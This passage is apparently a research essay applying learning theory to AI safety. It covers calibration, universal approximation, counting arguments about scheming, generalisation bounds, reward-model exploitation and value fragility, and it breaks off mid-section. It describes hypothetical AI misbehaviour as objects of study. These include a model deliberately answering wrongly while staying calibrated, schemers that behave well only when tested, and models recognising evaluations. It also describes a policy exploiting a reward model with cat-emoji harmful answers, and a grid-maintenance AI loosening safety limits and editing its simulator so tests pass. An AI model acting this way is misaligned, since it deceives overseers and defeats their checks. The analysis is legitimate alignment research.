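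Good calibration isn't evidence of honesty either. Suppose a model knows the answer to every question in a test, but deliberately answers 40% of them wrongly and reports 60% confidence every time. Its calibration error is 0. The model is blurring its forecasts as the steering analyst does, except that it also controls the event it is forecasting. Applying a scoring rule only to its confidence doesn't solve the problem. The evaluator has to score the answers as well, because the model could get a perfect Brier score by answering every question wrongly and reporting 0% confidence.

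Foster and Vohra's theorem is less of a worry for an ordinary calibration test, because their forecaster needs to see each outcome before making the next forecast, and a model that answers separate questions usually gets no such feedback. But a model that roughly knew its average accuracy could still pass by reporting that figure as its confidence on every question.

Grouping the questions gives the evaluator a better chance of catching the dishonest model. If the model answers some questions correctly in another setting, where it has no reason to withhold correct answers, the evaluator can check its confidence and its answers on those questions separately. A model that gets 40% of them wrong in the test is either unreliable or withholding correct answers, and calibration over the whole test would not reveal either problem.

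## Universal approximation and what training selects

According to *universal approximation* theorems, large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. Unlike calibration, which concerns the forecasts a model actually makes, these theorems describe what a type of model could do if somebody found the right settings. People cite the theorems as a reason to think neural networks can learn human values or reach general intelligence.

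A neural network combines many simple units, whose settings, called *weights*, training adjusts. With one hidden layer of $N$ units, it computes

$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

where $x$ is a list of input numbers, $\sigma$ is a fixed *activation function*, and $a_j$, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, considered continuous activation functions that approach 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. For every continuous function $f$ of inputs between 0 and 1, and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, some network of this form satisfies $|g(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ at every such input.

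In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for a much larger class of functions, including many with jumps. For this larger class, a close approximation may still be badly wrong on a small share of inputs. Hornik (1991) extended the result for continuous functions to every activation function that is continuous, bounded and not constant. Leshno and colleagues later showed that a continuous activation function works if and only if it isn't a polynomial, as Berzal (2026) explains in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*. If $\sigma(z) = z^2$, for example, every network computes a quadratic function, however many units it has.

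### Building a function from steps

We can build the approximation by hand when there is a single input. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) starts with a unit that has a very large weight. Its output $\sigma(w(x-t))$ is almost a step, close to 0 when $x$ is below $t$ and close to 1 when $x$ is above it. Subtracting a step at 0.4 from a step at 0.3 leaves a bump that is 1 between those points and 0 elsewhere. Scaling each bump to the height of the target function and putting the bumps side by side gives a staircase that follows the target.

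Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, counts the units this takes. If the target changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of $x$, steps spaced $\varepsilon/\rho$ apart keep the error within $\varepsilon$, so about $\rho/\varepsilon$ steps are enough. For $\rho = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 200 steps. With ten inputs, dividing the space into boxes of the same width takes $200^{10}$ boxes, or about $10^{23}$. (Cybenko's proof for several inputs avoids the boxes but doesn't construct a network either. It assumes that some continuous function is out of reach and derives a contradiction.)

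Some functions need far fewer units. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that if a function's rapid oscillations are weak enough, a network with $N$ units can achieve an average squared error proportional to $1/N$. Using a hundred times as many units then makes the typical error about ten times smaller, whether the network has one input or ten. The proof does not establish whether human values, or anything else people want a network to learn, belong to this class.

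### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't establish how large the network must be, and it also doesn't show that training will find the right weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Halverson points out that it may never reach excellent weights even when they exist.

The theorem also applies only to a *compact* set of inputs, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Suppose a network is accurate for inputs between 0 and 1, and we add one unit that contributes $1{,}000{,}000\,\sigma(100(x-5))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The output changes by less than $10^{-160}$ between 0 and 1, but by a million at $x = 10$.

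Even within the compact set, the theorem supports bad behaviour as well as good. Suppose a network reads ten numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a situation, and presses left if its output is above 0.5 and right otherwise. Left is always the safe choice. The training data consist of a million situations, each with the correct output of 1. A helpful function is $f(x) = 1$ everywhere. For a harmful one, let $D(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, measured by the largest difference in any of the ten numbers, and define

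$$h(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 1000\,D(x)\bigr).$$

Both functions are continuous and equal 1 on every training input, but $h$ is 0 at every input more than 0.001 away from all the training inputs. By the theorem, there is one network within 0.01 of $f$ and another within 0.01 of $h$. Both press left on every training input, but the second presses right on all but about $10^{-24}$ of the possible inputs. Because every continuous policy has some network close to it, we can't infer from universality how a particular network will behave.

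### Learners that succeed eventually

*Universal consistency* is a guarantee about learning as well as representation. A learning rule is universally consistent if, as the number of examples grows, its expected error rate approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve, whatever process generates the examples. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that this holds for a simple rule that labels a new case by a vote among the most similar examples, provided the number of examples that vote grows without limit but more slowly than the total.

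Universal consistency, like asymptotic optimality, doesn't depend on early performance. A learner that gives harmful answers until it has seen a billion examples, and then switches to Stone's rule, is also universally consistent. Sensible learners can be slow too. Luc Devroye proved that for any learning rule, and any sequence of sufficiently small error rates that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a process on which the rule's expected error never falls below the sequence, even though a perfect rule for that process exists.

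Such a process can put the difficulty in rare cases. Suppose 4% of all cases belong to a hundred billion equally rare kinds, and a coin toss has fixed the correct label for each kind. After a billion examples, a learner has seen only about 40 million of these kinds. It has to guess the labels of the others, so it gets nearly 2% of new cases wrong. If there were a thousand times as many kinds, even a hundred billion examples would hardly help. A theorem can guarantee success by a certain time only if it assumes something about how the cases resemble one another.

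### From representation to general intelligence

If the value people place on an outcome is a continuous function of its description, then some network approximates that function. This parallels a common argument for general intelligence, which holds that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, so a large enough network can represent it. But reversing the sign of every $a_j$ gives a network of the same size that approximates the negative of the value function just as accurately. The theorem therefore counters the claim that networks are too limited to represent human values at all, but it gives no reason to expect a trained network to represent them, or to act on them if it does.

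Universal approximation also does not mean that a particular network can compute every function. Language models use an architecture called the *transformer*, which has its own universal approximation theorem for sequences of limited size. Yet a given transformer performs only a fixed number of consecutive steps each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of one. Halverson explains that this puts some inherently sequential problems beyond a single pass. The limit is compatible with the theorem, which allows a different network for each target and tolerance. A model can take more steps by writing out intermediate ones and reading them back, for as long as it has room to write.

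Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument from universality for sound reasons. The theorem doesn't show that training on finite data will find the weights, it covers only compact sets, and it assumes there is a stable function to approximate. But they go further and hold that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, in which one history may differ permanently from the average over all possible histories. The data a machine receives in use will then differ from its training data, so a low training error doesn't guarantee good performance.

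The guarantee is indeed missing, but that doesn't prove that the machine will fail. The approximation theorems show that approximation is possible under certain conditions, and leave open what happens without them. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore wrong to think the theorems make it clear that the behaviour of complex systems is beyond mathematics.

Non-ergodicity alone doesn't show that machines must fail. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate it with a gamble that multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many people grows by 5% per round, while a typical person's wealth shrinks by about 5%. Two lines of arithmetic can model this gamble. The two-button world is also non-ergodic, and a short program can simulate it and avoid its trap. Landgrebe and Smith warn that simple cases don't generalise to real complex systems, so their conclusion depends on the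 further claim that nobody can ever obtain good enough models of such systems. They also think that human brains respond well to new situations without preparation. But people too learn from a limited past, with no guarantee that the future will resemble it, so the missing guarantee can't explain why brains would succeed where machines must fail.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on token sequences absent from their training data, once tests are good enough to reveal it. Current systems already handle many such sequences. Halverson reports that by early 2026 language models had solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős whose solutions were not in the literature. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Erdős had made in 1946. Landgrebe and Smith are right that leaked answers have inflated some benchmark scores,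 but no answer to the 1946 conjecture existed to leak. These results refute the prediction as stated, though they don't show that machines can handle every kind of novelty, because mathematics is more stable than a market or a conversation.

### Counting the functions that fit

A bad function like $h$ can exist without training ever finding it. According to *counting arguments*, we can't rely on training to avoid such functions, because if far more bad functions than good ones fit the training data, training will probably produce a bad one.

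The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith made an argument of this kind about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward. In that sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that would earn a high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which scheming deserves serious weight because it could arise in many ways and no one has yet explained why training would avoid it.

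Belrose and Pope (2024) parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit all the examples. Almost none of them gets even half of the remaining problems right. By this argument, the network should fail on new problems, but networks trained on this task do generalise. Larger networks, which can represent more bad functions, should also generalise worse, but they usually generalise better.

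Neural networks can represent these bad functions, as shown by an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that Belrose and Pope cite. The researchers rewarded networks for fitting the training data while failing on other data. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training set and no better than chance on a test set, just as a network close to $h$ would be. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of the test cases right. The researchers could therefore find bad networks by searching for them, but ordinary training did not produce one.

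The simple counting argument mistakenly treats all the functions, or all the goals, as equally likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Someone draws a random chord of a circle, and we want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if they choose two random endpoints, 1/2 if they choose a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if they choose a random midpoint. Without knowing how they draw the chord, we can't say which answer is right.

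One commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of describing them. The post's author objected that this counts descriptions rather than goals, and pointed out that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs again and again. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how people actually train AI. That seems fair, because the count shows how strongly the selection process would have to favor friendly goals, and we have to study the process to learn whether it does.

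The same mistake occurs in arguments that AI can't succeed. A 2024 paper by van Rooij and coauthors argues that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, because a fifteen-minute conversation has about $10^{270}$ possible situations. SE Gyges criticises this argument in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Nearly all of those situations are nonsense that a learning algorithm would never need to consider.

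### Simple functions and intended functions

A preference for simple functions explains much of what training selects. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on functions that map seven bits to one. The networks saw the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 possible inputs. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit those 64 examples, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

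Networks do much better when the target function is simple. Even before training, random weights are far more likely to produce a particular simple function than a particular complex one. Each extra bit of description length roughly doubles the number of functions but roughly halves the probability of each, so every level of complexity has about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference for individual simple functions by starting from more widely spread random weights. The altered networks still fitted the training data but made many more mistakes on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. Because the researchers changed the preference directly, the experiment is good evidence that the preference helps cause generalisation.

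This counts against $h$, whose definition contains a million training inputs, and in favour of $f$, which is a constant. But a harmful function can be simple too. If the first of the ten numbers happened to be below 0.5 in every training example, the following three rules all fit the data:

| Rule | Training inputs | New inputs, first number below 0.5 | New inputs, first number above 0.5 | Description |
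|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$: always press left | Left | Left | Left | Very short |
| $h$: press left only very near a training input | Left | Right, almost always | Right, almost always | A million inputs long |
| Press left only if the first number is below 0.5 | Left | Left | Right | Very short |

A single steep unit can represent the last rule. It would also pass any test whose inputs came from the same source as the training data.

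Lauro Langosco and colleagues observed something similar in an experiment that a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay described. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training episodes fixed this. A counting argument would not have predicted that such a small change would work, because countless strange rules also fit the new episodes. But choosing that change requires knowing which two rules the original training data don't distinguish.

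Belrose and Pope think this matters less than it seems. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots behave alike wherever the dots are flies, and evolution only needed frogs to catch food where they live. On this view, an AI's goals are just a way of describing its behaviour, so an AI that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goals in every sense that matters. This argument works for an AI whose situations resemble its training. If the AI gains abilities or responsibilities it never had in training, the difference between goals that produced the same behaviour in training may start to matter.

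Scheming is harder to rule out than the failures in the parody. Researchers can tell when a network has memorised its addition problems, because it fails on new ones. A schemer would answer the new problems correctly too, as long as it thought someone was testing it. Evidence that networks generalise from training data to test data therefore doesn't distinguish schemers from honest models.

Belrose and Pope also doubt scheming because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop it. A commenter added that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is very confident for an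 argument based on general tendencies of networks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more cautious. It notes that several goals fit the same training rewards, and that a deceptive model can score better than an honest one by exploiting flaws in how people specified the task. It also describes a preference for robust, high-level concepts, which could make a goal learned on short tasks carry over to much longer ones.

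Simplicity can favour the wrong solution even when the training data single out the right one. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple, misaligned solution $U$ with a complex, aligned solution $V$ that fits the data slightly better. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples, the odds between them are roughly

$$\log \frac{p(U)}{p(V)} \approx (\lambda_V - \lambda_U)\log n - (\ell_U - \ell_V)\,n,$$

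where $\lambda$ measures a solution's complexity and $\ell$ its average error per example. The advantage of simplicity grows only with $\log n$, and the advantage of accuracy grows with $n$, so the aligned solution wins in the end. But that can take a while. If the complexities differ by 10 and the errors by 0.001, the learner prefers the misaligned solution until it has seen about 117,000 examples.

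Gradient descent isn't Bayesian, so the formula is only a guide to ordinary training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues in which training followed the same pattern. Carroll's team trained transformers to work out a linear rule from a few examples. The networks first moved towards a simpler solution that generalised to new rules, which most people would have wanted, but later settled on a more complex one that had memorised the rules in the training data.

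## Low average error

Unlike a universal approximation theorem, a *generalisation bound* concerns the model that training produced. It puts an upper limit on how often the model will be wrong on new inputs, given how often it was wrong on the training data. Such bounds are probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning they hold with high probability over the choice of training data, and only up to a margin.

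Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, state a standard version. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $R(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$ on new inputs, $\hat R(h)$ is its error rate on $m$ training examples, and $P(h)$ is a weight assigned to the model before anyone saw the data. The examples must be independent draws from the same source as the new inputs.

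For one model chosen in advance, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on the examples by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. We choose $t$ separately for each model so that this bound equals $P(h)\,\delta$. Since the weights $P(h)$ add up to at most 1, the chance that any model's true error rate exceeds its error rate on the examples by more than its $t$ is at most $\delta$. Solving for $t$ gives the square root.

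### Ten errors a day

A model that is correct on 99.9999% of inputs and makes ten million decisions a day still makes about ten errors a day. A guarantee of this accuracy limits the number of errors, but not which decisions they affect or how much harm they do. They could be ten spelling mistakes or ten presses of the right-hand button in the two-button world. An agent therefore meets the guarantee even if it does the worst thing it can in one situation in a million, as long as it acts well in the rest.

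Random testing can easily miss an agent with an error rate of one in a million, which would pass 10,000 tests without a mistake 99% of the time. Being 95% confident that an error rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent tests with no errors. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that a model can seem safe in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

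Current models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations.

### When the bound exceeds 100%

The margin in the formula can be enormous for large networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to write down. With $P(h)$ set to $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ and a million examples, the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 7,400%. The margin would not fall below 100% without more than five billion examples. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that standard bounds often exceed 100% for this reason.

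Dziugaite and Roy (2017) explain in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that the classic bounds need at least as many training examples as the network has weights. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the bounds are vacuous even for a small network with 72 units in its first layer. Each image has 784 pixels, so those units have about 56,000 weights, roughly as many as there are training images.

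A vacuous bound isn't evidence that a network will do badly, and networks of this size usually do well on MNIST. Dziugaite and Roy obtained error bounds of 16–22% for networks with millions of weights on a two-class version of the task. The error on held-out images was about 3%. Their method looks for a large region of weights that all work nearly as well as the trained ones, because specifying a region takes less information than specifying an exact point. The bounds therefore apply to a network that draws its weights at random from the region with each use.

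### What bounds for language models certify

For language models, researchers shrink the margin by compressing the model so that it takes fewer bits to describe. Lotfi and colleagues calculated bounds for versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models compressed to about two bits per weight. The largest, with 70 billion weights, predicts the wrong next token at most 58.26% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The bound for the 7-billion-weight model is lower, at 47.5%, because a bigger model takes more bits to describe and all the bounds use the same 1.2 trillion tokens of text.

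*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bounds can improve as models get larger if the amount of data grows too. In the paper's typical case, a model has an average loss of about 2 on its training text, and the bound adds about 1.8. A loss of 2 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average. The bound guarantees about 2%, compared with 0.002% for a random guess among 50,000 tokens.

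These results come with two restrictions. They apply to the compressed models, so they may not hold for the originals, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out. They also cover only contexts that occur in the data used for the calculation. Lotfi and colleagues imagine keeping each of these contexts and drawing its next token again, so the theorem doesn't apply to a conversation with a new beginning. (They do find that the quantity they bound closely tracks performance on other tasks.)

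A more recent bound concerns whole answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study a model with 4 billion weights that learns from automatically checked answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They train a strong "teacher" model in the ordinary way, then train a "student" to imitate it while changing very few numbers, which they round to five possible values. Only the change from the original model counts towards the margin. If describing that change takes 5,000 bits, for example, the formula above gives a margin of about 6 percentage points with their 456,285 mathematics problems.

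The guaranteed accuracy is 6–11 points below the measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the model's accuracy before this training. This helps show whether the model learned to solve problems or merely memorised them. But the guarantee holds only if users ask questions like those in the training data, and it covers only whether answers pass the check. A programming model that writes correct code for 80% of tasks and deliberately sabotages one task in ten thousand gets almost the same guarantee as one that never sabotages anything.

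### Accurate rewards and ruinous policies

The assumption that new inputs resemble the training data is especially likely to fail when an agent's choices determine those inputs. Designers often can't write down a reward function, so they train a *reward model* to predict how people would rate an action, and then train a policy to get a high predicted reward. For language models, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training the policy can lead it to actions that were rare in the reward model's training data.

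Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when this goes wrong. Let $R(s,a)$ be the true reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, $\hat R$ the learned reward, and $D$ the distribution of the training data. The reward model's error is small if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\text{range of } R}\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

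Regret ranges from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. For a chosen limit $L$ on regret, $D$ is *safe* if every reward model with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$, and *unsafe* otherwise.

Lukas Fluri illustrates the problem, in a summary of the paper, with a chatbot that gets dangerous requests. People have taught the reward model to prefer refusals, but it has hardly ever seen harmful answers in some unusual style, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. We can put numbers on this:

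| Answer | Share of the training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer in plain style | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer with cat emojis | 0.1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The reward model has no error on 99.9% of its data, and its average error is $0.001 \times 1.1 = 0.0011$. But the policy with the highest learned reward always gives the harmful emoji answer, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 1.

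In general, $D$ is unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and $D$ gives a total probability below $\varepsilon$ to everything that policy does. A reward model can then overrate that policy's actions as much as necessary while staying accurate on average. Collecting different data doesn't always help. If we allow an error of 1% and there are 100 harmful styles, no dataset can devote more than 1% of its examples to each of them, so at least one style will always be rare enough to exploit.

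The other half of the result is more encouraging. If the data give every action in every situation some positive probability, then a sufficiently small error does guarantee low regret. It is enough that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of } J}{\text{range of } R}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where $J$ is a policy's total discounted reward. In the chatbot example, this requires an error below about $0.0007 \times L$. We can check the example directly. To make the emoji answer look as good as a refusal, the reward model has to raise its reward by 1, which adds 0.001 to the error, or lower the reward for refusals, which adds far more. So any reward model with an error below 0.001 produces a chatbot that always refuses.

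The difficulty is the factor $\min D(s,a)$, the probability of the rarest case. If a thousand unusual styles share that 0.1% of the data equally, the error has to be below one in a million. Real language models can give far more answers than this. Fluri and colleagues prove that their condition is within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the best possible condition of this form, so a better proof can't remove the problem. Penalizing departures from a base policy doesn't remove it either if that policy makes some bad answers rare enough.

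Fluri and colleagues analyse the worst case and do not establish how often training produces such reward models. But the second step of training searches for whatever the reward model overrates. If each of a thousand rare styles independently has a 1% chance of getting too high a reward, the chance that at least one does is more than 99.99%, and a strong optimiser will find it.

### How close a proxy has to be

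A learned reward is a *proxy* for what people value. Two analyses from 2026 concern how closely a proxy must match those values if an extremely powerful agent optimises it.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that passes an alignment test and then reshapes the world. People and the agent each assign every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agent passes the test if its values differ from the human values on at most a share $\beta$ of all states. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values *catastrophic* if optimising them ever more strongly brings the expected human value down to its minimum, whichever optimisation method the agent uses.

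Their example is an agent that controls two railway switches:

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four states, but it still crashes the trains. In general, if people consider no state perfect, an agent that disagrees with them about a single state can be catastrophic, because it can give the worst state the value 1. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 states, so an agent can agree with people on 99.9999% of them and still be catastrophic.

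The condition is less strict if people consider some states perfect. To be catastrophic, the agent then has to undervalue all of those states as well as overvalue the worst one. If half of all states are perfect, and people's values take at least three levels, catastrophe requires disagreement on more than half of all states. But ruling out catastrophe in this sense doesn't make the agent safe. An agent that correctly values the perfect states at 1 but also gives the crash a value of 1 isn't catastrophic by the definition, because some ways of optimising would avoid the crash, even though others would lead to it.

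The expected human value also depends on how strongly the agent optimises. Cross and colleagues describe one method that multiplies the initial probability of each state by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the agent's value for the state and $k$ is its optimising power, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the four railway states start out equally likely, the expected human value falls from 0.5 at $k=0$ to 0.26 at $k=10$ and 0.006 at $k=50$.

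A guarantee about every state would be enough. If the agent's values are within $\varepsilon$ of people's values everywhere, the state it likes best is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse for people than the best one, because the agent can overrate its favourite by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best state by at most $\varepsilon$. In the railway example with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent's favourite state is worth at least 0.8, which rules out the crash. But random tests can't establish closeness everywhere when there are too many states to check. Cross and colleagues find that catastrophic proxies exist in a continuous world however small a share of disagreement the test allows, because the agent's values can spike in a region too narrow for the test to detect.

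In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead measure how much information about the true reward $r^*$ a designer must give the agent. The designer sends a limited number of bits, which the agent uses to build a proxy $\hat r$. The agent also learns how the world works, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random, untrained weights falls over and does no great harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the whole world to get it. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between these two levels. They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires at least

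$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right]$$

bits. Here $q$ is slightly above the value of optimising a random reward function, and $p$ is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The first factor is there because the designer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so one good outcome isn't enough and the agent needs a long list of alternatives.

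If $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $q = 0.001$, the bracket is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the designer has to send about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect the designer to need far more bits in practice. In their example of an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software, each outcome is a whole record of future events, which could fill terabytes. The AI earns reward for few outages and for passing tests in a simulator. It therefore loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

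The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. People don't explain their preferences that way. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same reward, and argue that the number of bits would hardly fall. They assume that if one outcome in a group is possible, so are all the others. This seems too strong for a group like "the grid keeps working", which a competent agent can nearly always achieve in some way. Then $p$ is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. The theorem is better support for the claim that an arbitrary list of approved outcomes is inadequate than for the claim that nobody can specify a safe objective.

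Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with even a tiny amount of information about the true reward can do better than an uninformed policy if it optimises weakly enough. They note that their model fixes the objective before the agent starts to act, whereas a designer could keep correcting it.

### When average error is enough

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano argues that low average error is enough in *low-stakes* situations, as long as we keep correcting the AI. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that we care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI. When the inputs change, the AI may do badly for a while, but the mistakes it makes before it learns from the new inputs do little harm.

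To make this precise, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the AI outputs $y$ at step $t$ and acts as an aligned model would from then on. Write $y_t$ for what it actually outputs and $y_t^*$ for what the aligned model would output. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes aligned behaviour from the next step, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the total loss from using the actual AI is

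$$\sum_t \left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right],$$

the sum of the losses from single decisions. This is the kind of sum that no-regret algorithms keep small. If one decision can change utility by at most $\rho$, and new data take $k$ steps to affect the AI, Christiano's target is a total loss of order $\rho k\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps.

Suppose each decision can cost at most one cent and retraining takes 100 steps. Ignoring the constant factor, the target allows a loss of \$1,000 out of a possible \$10,000 over a million decisions, or 10%. Over a hundred million decisions, it allows \$10,000 out of \$1 million, or 1%. In the two-button world, however, $\rho$ is as large as the total the agent could ever earn, so the same target allows the agent to lose everything.

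The standard proof behind Christiano's argument doesn't cover neural networks, because it needs a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function and theirs isn't convex. He expects a similar bound to hold relative to the best model that training can find, and knows of no experiments that contradict this. He also assumes that the designers have a good training objective, and considers finding one the main difficulty. Without one, an AI could still do great harm in a low-stakes world through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

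An objection to relying on average error is that mistakes can be correlated. Suppose 11 copies of a model vote on each decision and each copy is wrong 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong less than once in a billion decisions. If the copies all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single copy. Similarly, an electricity grid might survive if ten power stations were wrongly shut down over a year, but not if all ten were shut down in the same minute.

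Christiano's definition does account for this, but it requires a larger $\rho$. If the grid can lose nine stations safely, the first nine mistakes do little harm and the tenth is a disaster, so $\rho$ has to be large enough to cover the tenth. The argument therefore survives correlated mistakes, but they show that a situation may not be low-stakes even though each decision looks harmless on its own. Christiano's assumption explicitly requires that all the world's AI systems together can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources, and it is much harder to be confident of that than of how much harm one typical mistake would do.

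An adversary can also make rare mistakes common. If a model fails on one input in a million, an attacker who finds that input can send it with every request. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that arguments about average behaviour give little assurance against such an attacker. It also asks whether the same kind of continuous training could work on actions that an AI merely proposes. If a reviewer could reliably catch a disastrous proposal before the AI carried it out, the mistake would lead only to a rejected proposal, and the AI could learn from it with no more harm than from any other mistake.

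## Guarantees tied to a trusted person's behaviour

No agent can match the best policy in both the two-button world and its mirror image, so that comparator asks too much. A trusted person is a more modest one. If $G$ is the set of agents whose value from the first step is at most $\varepsilon$ below the person's, then

$$\inf_{\pi \in G} V_\mu^{\pi} \ge V_\mu^{\text{person}} - \varepsilon.$$

Even the worst agent that meets this guarantee is nearly as good as the person. The person can also supply information that the agent lacks. If the person knows which of the two worlds they are in, they will press the button that gives reward, and an agent that watches the first press doesn't have to risk choosing the wrong button. An agent can use the person's knowledge by asking for help, imitating them, or limiting how far it departs from their behaviour.

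### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a new situation $x_t$ in each round. It either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is therefore a product, and regret compares two products:

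$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \text{mentor's action}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, a_t).$$

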